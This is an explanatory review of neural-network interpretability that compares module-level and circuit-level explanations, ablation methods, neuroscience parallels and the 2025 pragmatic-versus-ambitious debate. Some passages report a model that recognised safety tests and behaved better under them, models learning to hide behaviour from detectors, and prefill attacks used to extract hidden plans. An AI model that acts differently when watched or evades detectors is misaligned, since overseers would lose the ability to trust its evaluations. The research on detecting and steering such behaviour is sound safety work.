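# Explaining neural networks by large functional modules or by small circuits

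## What modules and circuits are, and how explanations of them are tested

Training a neural network adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are right often enough, but it leaves no record of how the finished network works. Researchers have tried to find out in two ways. One, which comes from neuroscience, is to find a large group of units (numbers computed inside the network) that seems to serve some broad function, such as grammar, and check the guess by disabling the group. The other is to start from a single narrow behaviour, such as completing one kind of sentence, and work out which few parts of the network produce it and what each part computes.

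Both routes aim at what philosophers of science call a mechanistic explanation, which names the parts of a system and shows how their organisation produces the thing to be explained. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that writing out a whole network as one enormous mathematical function would not explain why it gave a particular answer. They also warn that an outside program may recover information from a network's activity that the network itself does not use. So both routes rely on intervention, in which researchers change a part of the network and see how the output changes.

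### Transformers, circuits and modules

Many of the networks discussed below are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a block of neurons, usually called an MLP, which works on one position at a time. Each component reads the list, computes something and adds the result back in, so the list is a running sum of everything added so far. This sum is usually called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a communication channel that all the components share. After the last layer, the network turns the sum at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

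Because of the running sum, any component can affect any later one, however many layers lie between them. GPT-2 small, a small, older language model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, and *MechRL* (2026) reports roughly 32,000 connections among them. Testing each connection takes a separate run of the network, so researchers often use attribution patching instead. This method quickly estimates a part's causal effect by multiplying the change in the part's output between two inputs by a gradient (the rate at which the network's output responds to small changes in that part).

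A circuit is a small set of connected components in a network that researchers claim produces one specific behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example in which a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer then responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score of "Prize". No other component matters in this example, so the head and the neuron fully explain this one small behaviour.

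A module is a group of units that together carry out a broad function. It is larger than a circuit and less precisely defined. The standard example is the human brain's language network, a set of regions that respond more to well-formed sentences than to lists of non-words. The counterpart in a language model might be a few hundred units that matter for grammar and little else. Finding such a group locates a function but doesn't yet explain how the units perform it.

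### Groups by wiring and groups by function

Engineers can build modules into a network by dividing it into separate sub-networks, or modules can form during training without being planned. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, call these architectural and emergent modularity. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) points out that separate parts need not acquire meaningful roles.

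Wiring and function can also fail to match in networks that nobody divided into modules. A survey, *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), describes image classifiers in which the connections within clusters of neurons are stronger than the connections between clusters. This is easy to measure by comparing the two sets of connections. But in the experiments in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), only extreme separation in the wiring led to separation in function, and fairly strong separation in the wiring could occur with none in function. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) raises a similar doubt about groups of units that are active together. A cluster is therefore only a candidate module until its function has been shown.

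Another difficulty is that many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron might be active for both legal citations and recipes. One explanation, known as superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Two tasks that depend on different features can then use the same head or neuron, so disabling it harms both. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes such mixed responses as pervasive in most transformer-based models, which makes it risky to sort units individually into named groups.

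### What to put in place of a disabled part

Ablation means disabling one part of a network while the rest keeps running. Later components still take input from that part, so researchers must replace its output with some other value, and their choice of value greatly affects the result.

Zero is the simplest replacement value. Suppose a unit's value is always between 4 and 6 during training, and a later component in effect subtracts 5 from it and acts on the remainder. That remainder is always between −1 and 1, but setting the unit to zero makes it −5. Any resulting errors may have nothing to do with the unit's role. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave up zeroing in their study of GPT-2 small partly because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts may rely on a unit's average as a constant.

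Replacing the unit's value with its average, here 5, avoids that problem. This removes what varies from one text to the next but, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) stresses, keeps what stays the same. Averages can also mislead, because a unit that is always either 0 or 10 never takes the value 5.

The remaining option is to run the network on another input and copy the unit's value from that run. Every value copied this way occurs naturally in the network, and the choice of input determines what the ablation removes. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". Copying values from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language or type of sentence, while copying them from an Italian version of the prompt changes the language but not the landmark. The method misses components that the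 change of input does not affect. For example, swapping one place for another does not reveal the components that mark the answer as a place.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from replacing a component's value into two kinds. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, when it makes the network treat the input as a different input, or as something unlike anything in its training. They searched for the constant value that does the least damage, and argued that any harm beyond that minimum must be spoofing. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to supply a name, the minimum for the median component was 11.1% of the damage from zeroing, 33.0% of the damage from averaging, 17.7% of the damage from using values from random other inputs, and 88.9% of the damage from using values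 from a matched input that differed only in its names. By this argument, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component on this task was spoofing.

Zero is sometimes a better replacement value than the average. In the image classifiers tested in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages, perhaps because many units in such networks are at zero for most images anyway. The important thing about a replacement value is whether the rest of the network ordinarily receives it.

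### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the part is enough to produce it. Ablation tests necessity. To test sufficiency, researchers run the network on an input that does not produce the behaviour, replace a part's value with the value it takes on an input that does, and check whether the behaviour appears.

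The two tests can give different results. Suppose that, in the "Nobel Peace" network, the input that does not produce "Prize" is random words. Ablating either the head or the neuron destroys the completion, so both are necessary. Restoring the head alone has no effect, because the neuron also depends on "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, but only because the restored value already includes the head's contribution. Claims of sufficiency therefore need a stricter test, which keeps the whole circuit running and ablates everything outside it.

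A test of necessity can mislead when parts are redundant. If either of two parts can do the job, ablating only one changes nothing, so each seems to play no role when tested alone.

### A circuit that is faithful but incomplete

A hypothetical network uses four parts to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Part R writes the name of the country into the running sum. Part M, in a later layer, converts "France" to "Paris" and adds "Paris" to the sum. Part K, later still, can make the same conversion but adds "Paris" only if the sum does not already contain it. Part O turns the sum into an answer. The network scores 10 when its output strongly favors "Paris" and 0 when it favors no answer.

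A researcher measures what each part adds on ordinary prompts. She finds that only R, M and O add anything, so she proposes them as the circuit. To test it, she ablates everything else, which here is just K.

| Parts ablated in both | Whole network | Proposed circuit (K always off) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| O | 0 | 0 |
| M | 9 | 0 |

The top row shows the usual test of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the computation that the network really performs. Researchers mostly measure it by whether the explained part alone reproduces the behaviour, and here the circuit does so perfectly. In the bottom row, M is removed, and the real network still outputs "Paris" through K, whereas the circuit alone cannot. Because it omits K, the circuit lacks completeness, which requires an explanation of a behaviour to include every part that the network uses for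 it.

Minimality, the requirement that every included part is needed, has to allow for the same situation. Removing only K from the full set of four changes nothing, so a test that removed parts one at a time would exclude it again. K's contribution shows only once M is also removed. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses "completeness" differently, to mean how far performance collapses when the circuit is removed. By that standard the invented circuit would get the highest possible score, since removing R and O stops the network whatever K does.

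An explanation that omits K, which does nothing in an undamaged network, can still predict ordinary answers, but it will fail to predict what happens when somebody edits or disables M. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in GPT-2 small. Removing the three heads that chiefly supply a name reduces the model's preference for the right name by only about 11%, because eight other heads make up most of the loss. The paper also proves that a fully dormant backup and a part with no role at all can give identical results on every measurement of single parts in the intact network.

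"Dormant" may be the wrong word for some of these parts. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) weakened an important part by degrees instead of switching it off. In four language models judging true and false statements, 52 of the 81 downstream directions they tested worked against the important part, and did so less in proportion as it weakened. A backup that waits for a failure should instead stay inactive until the important part weakens past a threshold. If their reading holds more widely, parts like K are often active all along, and leaving them out is harder to justify.

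Adding K makes the account complete, but only for capitals. Coverage is the share of a network's behaviour that an explanation addresses, and an account can be complete for one behaviour but have almost no coverage. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces in detail how three language models learn two labels from at most a dozen examples in a prompt. It excludes instructions, long tasks and the handling of many classes. Coverage is also hard to measure, because nobody has a list of everything a language model does.

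### What would make a module label faithful

The circuit test cannot be applied to modules unchanged, because nobody expects the grammar units to produce grammatical sentences with the rest of the network switched off. But labeling a group of units "arithmetic", for example, is still a claim that can be false.

Disabling the group should then harm arithmetic, and do so more than disabling a random group of the same size. Gao and Gao disabled six heads to which they had assigned a specific role, but this had no more effect than disabling six random heads in the same layers, because about twenty heads acting together performed the role.

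The group should also be selective, meaning that it matters little for anything else. Hanna and colleagues explain why a drop in performance proves little without selectivity. Some units in language models reach values up to twenty times larger than others in the same layer. A localiser picks units by how differently they respond to two sets of inputs, so it tends to select these units just because their values are large. Zeroing them can severely impair the model's performance across tasks, including arithmetic. Better evidence is a double dissociation, in which damage to one group impairs arithmetic but not spelling, and damage to another does the reverse.

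Even among circuits, selectivity is hard to find. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When they built the circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. With circuits built from single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the typical example's circuit. A second method of choosing the parts gave a similar contrast between heads and neurons. At the level of heads and layers, however, the two methods' circuits for the same task had less in common than the first method's circuits for two different tasks. A researcher who reports a selective group should therefore state the size of the parts and the method used to choose them.

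Finally, the label should predict behaviour on tasks that were not used to find the group. If the researcher found the "arithmetic" units with sums written in digits, disabling them should make the network worse at sums written in words but not at copying telephone numbers. If the network instead gets worse at copying but not at the word sums, the units probably process digits rather than do arithmetic.

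## The arguments for starting from modules and for starting from circuits

Nobody can test every possible module or circuit in a large network, so researchers must choose where to look first. Both camps draw on the history of biology, with supporters of modules citing the mapping of the brain and supporters of circuits citing the microscope.

### The case for modules

Neuroscientists have linked many functions, including language, memory storage and emotional responses, to particular regions of the brain, often without knowing how those regions work. Such a map explains little by itself, but it helps later researchers decide where to look. Advocates of starting from modules argue that artificial networks should also be studied in this order, by locating functions before explaining how they work. Brains and networks both spread information over very large numbers of units, and both learn gradually,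 so knowledge of brains is a reasonable basis for first guesses about networks.

A module in this sense can exchange information with the rest of the network. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a stricter notion, in which a module of the mind works only with its own information. A module's members could in theory be scattered across the network and only weakly connected to each other, but if they are strongly connected, researchers could find them from the wiring. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2021) gave some support for this approach when it reported that many trained networks divide into clusters more cleanly than comparable random ones.

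Starting from modules is attractive in practice because crude measurements might be enough. Suppose a network sometimes deceives its users. Something like a brain scan might be all researchers need to find the units that are active whenever it deceives anyone, though they would need a detailed account of how the network represents facts and plans to read the content of a particular lie. If those units form a module, engineers could delete it by setting its weights to zero, a proposal known as module pruning. This would probably damage some useful abilities too, so the engineers would then train the network further, hoping to restore those abilities without bringing back the deception.

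Module pruning would help most where developers have little control over what a network learns early on. Language models pick up offensive content because nobody can filter all of it out of a huge sample of the internet. Developers could zero the neurons most responsible for that content, then continue training on a smaller, more trustworthy set of texts. The same might work for agents that learn aggression from training alongside other agents. It might even make sense to train a network to misbehave in limited ways, so that the bad behaviour gathers in one place where engineers can remove it. These uses are speculative, because nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will have modules that match the traits people want to remove.

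The plan also requires the module to be both selective and complete. If it isn't selective, deleting it will destroy other abilities that are hard to restore. It is incomplete if a backup, like part K in the invented "Paris" network, can also produce deception. The trait will then survive the deletion, and further training might strengthen the backup. Experiments that disable the neurons tied to one domain of a language model test selectivity. To test the whole plan, researchers would have to retrain the network and then look for the trait again in situations that weren't used to find the module.

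The argument from the brain is incomplete because, however many similarities networks and brains share, people might still come to understand them differently. Networks have more in common with brains than with support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, but the right way to understand networks might fit neither. There is also reason to expect a difference, since researchers can read every weight in an artificial network, rerun it on exactly the same input and compute gradients through it, none of which they can do with a living human brain. Neuroscientists may have begun with regions partly because regions were what their instruments could measure. If so, the order in which they worked is no guide for people with better access.

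One reply is to treat the brain as a base rate, a starting estimate to adjust as researchers find specific differences between brains and networks. This is sensible, but the estimate helps little if there are many differences. With that many exceptions, researchers could equally start from how people understand houses.

The argument is stronger when it relies on evidence of modularity rather than on the resemblance. Brains and other biological systems show modularity, and some trained networks seem to as well. Perhaps any large system that develops through many small improvements tends to become modular. Researchers can check this claim one network at a time.

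Networks may not divide neatly into modules, however, because training rewards performance, and mixing functions together can improve it. If one part of a network represents goals and another makes plans, training them together may lead the planning part to encode some of the goals itself. Even human engineers, who benefit from tidy divisions when they read their own code, don't always produce them. InnoDB, the storage engine of the widely used MySQL database, for example, contains one function about 1,500 lines long.

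### The case for circuits

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if researchers spent thousands of hours studying single neurons, and even single weights. They had been doing this with InceptionV1, an image classifier. They reported that many of the weights made sense once they knew what the connected neurons detected, which they had not expected.

Olah and colleagues set out their position as three claims, modeled on the three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong position even at the risk of being wrong.

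1. *Features are the basic units of neural networks.* A feature is something the network detects, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted sum w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ of the activations a₁ to aₙ of the neurons in one layer. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.
2. *Weights connect features into circuits.* Many of the circuits they studied had fewer than a dozen features, and they held that people can study such circuits rigorously.
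3. *Similar features and circuits form in different networks.* They called this universality.

The first two claims rest on examples worked out in detail, chiefly in one network. For universality, they had only what they called anecdotal evidence that a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, appeared in several image classifiers. If universality were false, research on circuits would still be possible but less valuable. Researchers could infer little about one network from findings about another, so they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that developers stopped replacing them.

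Olah and colleagues argue for starting small because claims about small circuits are easier to test. Interpretability, the study of how trained networks work, had no agreed way of judging its results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted studies with human users, but both mostly measure whether a method is useful, and Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether its findings are true. Claims that are both precise and reliably true are very hard to make about the behaviour of an entire network, but easier to make about a handful of neurons. Someone who claims that a neuron detects curves because of its connections to certain earlier neurons should be able to predict what will happen when the weights of those connections change, and a wrong prediction counts against the claim. If the circuit is small enough, the prediction can be worked out mathematically.

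A module label is harder to refute than a proposed circuit. If disabling the "language" units leaves grammar intact, a defender can say that the group was slightly too small or that the test sentences were too easy. The label becomes as testable as a circuit only when someone specifies in advance which tasks the network should do worse on and by how much.

Claims about circuits are easier to test but cover less of the model, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a whole model into statements about its circuits. Polysemantic neurons make this harder. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations between meanings, which researchers can't consider separately.

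Even without that complication, understanding the parts may not be enough to understand the whole. Someone could read a complete catalogue of the stones, beams and hinges in a Gothic cathedral without learning that the building has flying buttresses, or what they are for. A circuit also includes the connections between parts, but these may not be enough either. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all its neurons and their connections, but the map was not sufficient to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. The worm is a slightly harder case than an artificial network, because a wiring diagram lacks the exact strength of each connection, which researchers can look up in an artificial network.

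He and colleagues also use the example of flocking. A bird in a flock steers towards the average heading of its neighbours, and nobody could discover this rule by studying one bird alone. But the rule still describes what each bird does, and a researcher who watched several birds together could work upward from it to the shape of the flock. So the example shows that small parts need to be studied in their surroundings, but not that one cannot start with them.

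### Explaining a part exactly or the whole roughly

Both approaches discard most of the network, since nobody could take in all of it. Erik Jenner (2022), in *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, distinguished them by what they discard. One can explain part of the computation fully, or describe all of it approximately. He compared the first to a chapter of a book and the second to a summary. Someone who has read only the first chapter knows exactly what it says but not how the story ends, while a summary gives a rough account of the whole story without its wording.

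Mathematicians call these a subset and a quotient. A subset keeps some of a set's members and drops the rest. A quotient keeps all the members but sorts them into groups and treats each group as a single element. Sorting the whole numbers into odd and even gives a quotient with two elements.

Applying this to a network gives two ways to simplify its behaviour. The network computes a function f from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y.

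- **Subset:** choose some inputs A within X and describe f on those alone. This is the restricted function f|A : A → Y, which gives the exact output for every input in A and nothing for any other.
- **Quotient:** choose a map q that sorts the outputs into groups, and describe f followed by q. This is the composed function q ∘ f : X → Y/~, where Y/~ is the set of groups. It covers every input but gives only the group to which the output belongs.

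In an invented example, X is all possible prompts, A is the set of prompts asking for a capital city, and q replaces each word with its general type.

| Prompt x | Output f(x) | Prediction from the subset | Prediction from the quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Paris | Paris | a name |
| The capital of Japan is | Tokyo | Tokyo | a name |
| She opened the | door | none | a common noun |
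| 7 + 5 = | 12 | none | a number |

These formulas describe only behaviour, whereas Jenner was interested in the internal structure that produces it. A simple program fitted only to the network's answers would not be a quotient explanation in his sense, however well it matched them. He called the link between parts of the network and parts of its behaviour a vague intuition that probably has exceptions. For example, studying a few random neurons might not let anyone predict the exact output for even one input.

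With that caution, the distinction sorts existing research fairly well. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which supplies a name in one kind of sentence, is a typical subset. The claim that image classifiers detect simple shapes in their early layers and build objects from them in later ones is a quotient. Sorting neurons into clusters also produces a quotient. An explanation can be both. When researchers worked out how a small network adds numbers in modular arithmetic (where counting wraps round, as on a clock), they explained nearly everything the network did, so the result was both a very large subset and a very detailed quotient.

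A commenter on Jenner's post reversed the analogy. On this reading, a small piece of a network, such as one neuron, is more like a quotient, because it acts as a simple filter that applies to a great many inputs and reduces each of them to very little. A broad model of the whole network holds only under certain conditions, which pick out a subset of the inputs. Both readings are reasonable. A curve detector computes a value for every image the classifier receives, and a researcher can understand that value thoroughly without being able to predict the final label of any image. A description such as "arithmetic" may fit a group of units on some kinds of sum and not on others. The size of a part therefore doesn't by itself determine which inputs an explanation applies to or how much it predicts about them, so both have to be checked for each explanation.

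Jenner expected the two approaches to work better together than apart, and suggested several ways to combine them. A rough map of modules could help researchers choose which circuits to study, since a part that reasons about human psychology may matter more than one that does simple perception. It would also let many people work on separate modules at once, which is hard when nobody knows where one module ends and another begins. Knowing what a module is for should make its details easier to decipher. For example, researchers will understand a group of neurons faster if they already suspect it belongs to a system for searching through possible moves. Conversely, understanding a few neurons in detail can rule out a mistaken account of the whole.

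That last proposal only works if the modules interact in simple ways. If each module depends on the internal details of the others, they can't be explained separately. In 2022, Jenner had the impression that most researchers were working on subsets, perhaps because experiments on small circuits were easier, while finding good high-level descriptions required new ideas.

### What neuroscience has already tried

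Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether to begin with behaviour or with neurons. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this history that both sides have promised too much.

Their main example of a bottom-up approach that disappointed is the connectome, a complete map of the connections in a brain. Its supporters expected regularities in a sufficiently detailed map to reveal how the brain produces thought. They fell short because a given circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one mental function, and because there is too much to examine. Researchers have to choose what to look at, and they choose according to what they already believe.

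Vilas and colleagues see the same hidden assumptions in research on circuits, which its supporters present as a way to avoid starting from a theory. Researchers have to decide which components to study, at what level of detail, which inputs to vary and which changes in behaviour to record, and then they have to interpret the results. They also tend to start with small networks and simple tasks, assuming without any guarantee that their methods will work on the large systems they care about. The assumption about level of detail has already caused trouble once, when many researchers looked for meaning in single neurons and then had to look at directions instead because of superposition.

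People who start from the top take a familiar human concept and look for units that match it. They usually find some, but a quite different mechanism could produce the same match. Knowing where something happens without knowing how it works can also mislead them. For example, researchers located facts in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but later work showed that intervening there did not edit those facts as expected. Similarly, neuroscientists knew for a long time where the circuits involved in speech were, but they understood them much better only after proposing what steps speech processing requires.

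Both groups recommend a remedy from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system. He and colleagues illustrate them with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying when a column exceeds nine. At the implementation level, it does this with gears or silicon chips. One couldn't learn from the implementation alone that the machine is adding, or from the fact that it adds whether it uses decimal or binary.

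Vilas and colleagues add a fourth level, for basic operations, and work through how a language model might recall that the capital of France is Paris. They first define the task exactly: given a subject (France) and a relation (capital), supply the missing attribute. One candidate algorithm raises the scores of words associated with the subject, with the relation and with the two together, then combines these scores and picks the highest-scoring word. Its basic operation might be a lookup, in which a "key" responds to a pattern such as "France" and a paired "value" supplies related words. At the lowest level, MLP layers can carry out such lookups. Each level limits the others, so if the MLP layers turned out not to contain suitable keys, the researchers would have to find another implementation for the algorithm or replace it.

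Applying the scheme to deception shows how much the plan to delete a module assumes. He and colleagues ask at the computational level what deception means for an AI system, and at the algorithmic level how a model combines its representation of the truth with an intention to mislead. They ask only at the implementation level whether the representations are in particular parts of the network or spread throughout it. Module pruning depends on the representations being in particular parts. Even if they are, a researcher who hasn't established what deception means can't be sure that the units she deletes are responsible for deception rather than, say, for writing fiction.

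Levels can make a research programme more orderly, but they don't make any particular claim true. To check individual claims, Vilas and colleagues recommend severe tests, a term from philosophy of science for tests that a false claim would probably fail. They ask how likely a method is to show that a proposed mechanism is absent when it is. Researchers can check this by applying the method to a system whose design they already know. A striking picture of what a neuron detects, or a drop in performance after an ablation, is not a severe test if the same result would often appear when the explanation was wrong.

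### The dispute over full understanding

In December 2025 the disagreement shifted from where to begin to how much anyone should hope to understand. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. It would now work on specific safety problems, use the simplest method that succeeded and judge itself by results on measurable tasks. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, that year, Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead".

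The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers had been scoring these tools by how accurately they reconstructed the original activations, but some error always remained, and nobody could say how much was acceptable or what reducing it would allow them to do. The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Other obstacles to full understanding included the tendency of networks to compensate for ablated parts, superposition, and the growing use of models that take many steps and call on outside tools.

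*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for tying research to concrete tasks. Its leading example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in an existing set of safety tests, apparently because it often detected that it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to obtain a direction associated with being tested, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda's team considered whether subtracting the direction might itself have introduced this behaviour, and thought it unlikely. The researchers did not know in any detail how the model recognised a test.

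The reasoning for using this direction is similar to that for module pruning, although the direction is neither a module nor a circuit. In both cases, a crude intervention is supposed to be useful before anyone can explain the mechanism. Unlike module pruning, the DeepMind team's approach doesn't require the network to have separable parts. It requires only that the intervention pass a test that matters.

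Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. His strongest reason is that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning. Future AI systems will probably differ a good deal from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will fail. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but together they can mislead, whereas a proper debugger may show at once that several assumptions were wrong.

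Gao also argued that ambitious research does have a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a network's activations with values predicted from their explanations, or ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest such tests that he and his colleagues can devise. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve, though a critic could take it as evidence that the goal is out of reach.

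The progress he cites is that circuits have become smaller. The GPT-2 small circuit for supplying names has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team trained networks from scratch to have very few connections, and explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity in them with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter ablation test. The team built those networks to be easy to understand, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary networks contain equally simple circuits. Gao acknowledges the difference and guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

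One commenter replied that full human understanding is impossible, because no person can hold in mind all the detail that a large model contains. Looking up details as needed doesn't solve the problem, because to be certain of the answer to even one question, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. A defender of the ambitious programme could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those from methods that take less effort. But the commenter said it is then unclear how the programme would still differ from the pragmatic one.

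The two approaches may still differ in how well they hold up when developers use them to train models. If developers train a model to satisfy a detector of bad behaviour, the model may learn to hide the behaviour from the detector. Another of Gao's commenters argued that every method based on finding a signal and optimising against it has this weakness, and that deeper understanding might hold up better because developers could correct the cause of a problem. This is untested, because nobody yet understands a large model well enough to try it.

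Critics of the pragmatic programme object that important discoveries rarely begin with a clear use. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, objects to judging work with interpretability tools by whether it improves a chosen measure of performance. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It also warns that its own measures can mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model openly states its intention to lie could do very well on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie.

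The two sides disagree more about what to expect from the evidence than about the evidence itself. The DeepMind team says it would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if the method demonstrably solved an important task. Gao considers an "interpretable GPT-1", a full explanation of OpenAI's first GPT model, a plausible goal, and achieving it would greatly strengthen his position. It would strengthen his position further if the explanation exposed a fault that prompting, steering and reading the model's written reasoning had all missed.

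The pragmatic position depends on simple methods continuing to work as models change, and researchers can begin to test that now. One such method, the prefill attack, forces a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. A commenter on the DeepMind post predicted that more capable models would learn to recognize this, and proposed training a current model to know about such attacks and checking whether the method still extracts any information.

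## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

A method of explanation is easier to judge on a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience this way in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They treated a simple computer chip as if it were a brain, and compared what the standard analyses suggested with what engineers know the chip does. In 2024, Vilas and colleagues recommended such checks for research on neural networks.

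### The chip and its three behaviours

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a virtually identical version, an Atari games console. An earlier project had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out the connections between the processor's 3,510 main transistors, which are small switches with three terminals. The wiring diagram was accurate enough for a simulation of the chip to run the original games and record the state of every transistor and wire at each moment.

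Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall served as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was slow and had no controls, so nobody played the games. Each one started up and ran for ten simulated seconds.

Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in registers (small stores inside the chip). The addition is done by an adder, which is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A successful analysis should lead towards some part of this account. Neuroscientists have no comparable account of the brain, so they can't check their analyses in the same way.

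### Transistors that stopped only one game

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw its first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| none | 1,565 |
| one | 186 |
| two | 200 |
| all three | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

The 186 transistors whose loss stopped only one game perform simple operations that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore reject the idea that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. Many people would apply the reasoning behind that idea to the brain, naming an area after a behaviour if damage to the area abolished that behaviour and spared two others.

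A general-purpose part can seem to serve only one game. As a simplified example, suppose a fault in one transistor keeps an adder's carry digit at 0.

| Sum | Correct result in binary | Result with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 0 + 1 | 01 | 01 |
| 1 + 0 | 01 | 01 |
| 1 + 1 | 10 | 00 |

If only Donkey Kong happens to need the last sum before its first frame, only Donkey Kong will fail. The transistor is still not specific to Donkey Kong, because everything specific to the game is in its program, which the chip reads from outside. A fourth game that needed the same sum would fail too, and a version of Donkey Kong with slightly different start-up code might still run.

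The "Donkey Kong" label would therefore pass a test of selectivity on these three games but fail to predict what happens on a new one. Testing more games would show that the label is wrong but wouldn't reveal the adder. Jonas and Kording would have preferred a simpler task for that purpose, such as making the processor repeat one mathematical operation, so that they could match a lesion to that operation.

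The list also depends on how they disabled transistors. They forced each one permanently on, so a transistor that is nearly always on anyway could look unnecessary, and forcing it off might give a different result. They also used the first frame as the measure, so a part that a game needs only later counts as having no effect.

Damage can locate a function correctly when the damaged part corresponds to the task. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagined a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The ones with faulty displays all have damaged video cards, so she correctly concludes that the display needs the card, but she still doesn't know how the card works. Jonas and Kording accept that removing their system's whole graphics chip might show roughly what the chip is for, but they don't count that as understanding.

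### Activity that looked like a brain's

The other analyses left the chip intact and looked for patterns in its activity. In neuroscience, a tuning curve shows how a cell's firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with curves that peaked at one brightness and others with more complicated curves. None of the five examples they present directly helps set brightness. The tuning probably appeared because both brightness and the transistors' activity changed with the stage of the game.

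To study correlations, the researchers recorded which of 64 transistors switched on together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were barely correlated, yet a model that assumed the transistors act independently failed badly at predicting how many would be active at once. Groups of neurons show the same combination, and neuroscientists often hope to use it to learn how neurons interact. In the microprocessor, simple switches produced it, so the pattern alone reveals little about the mechanism.

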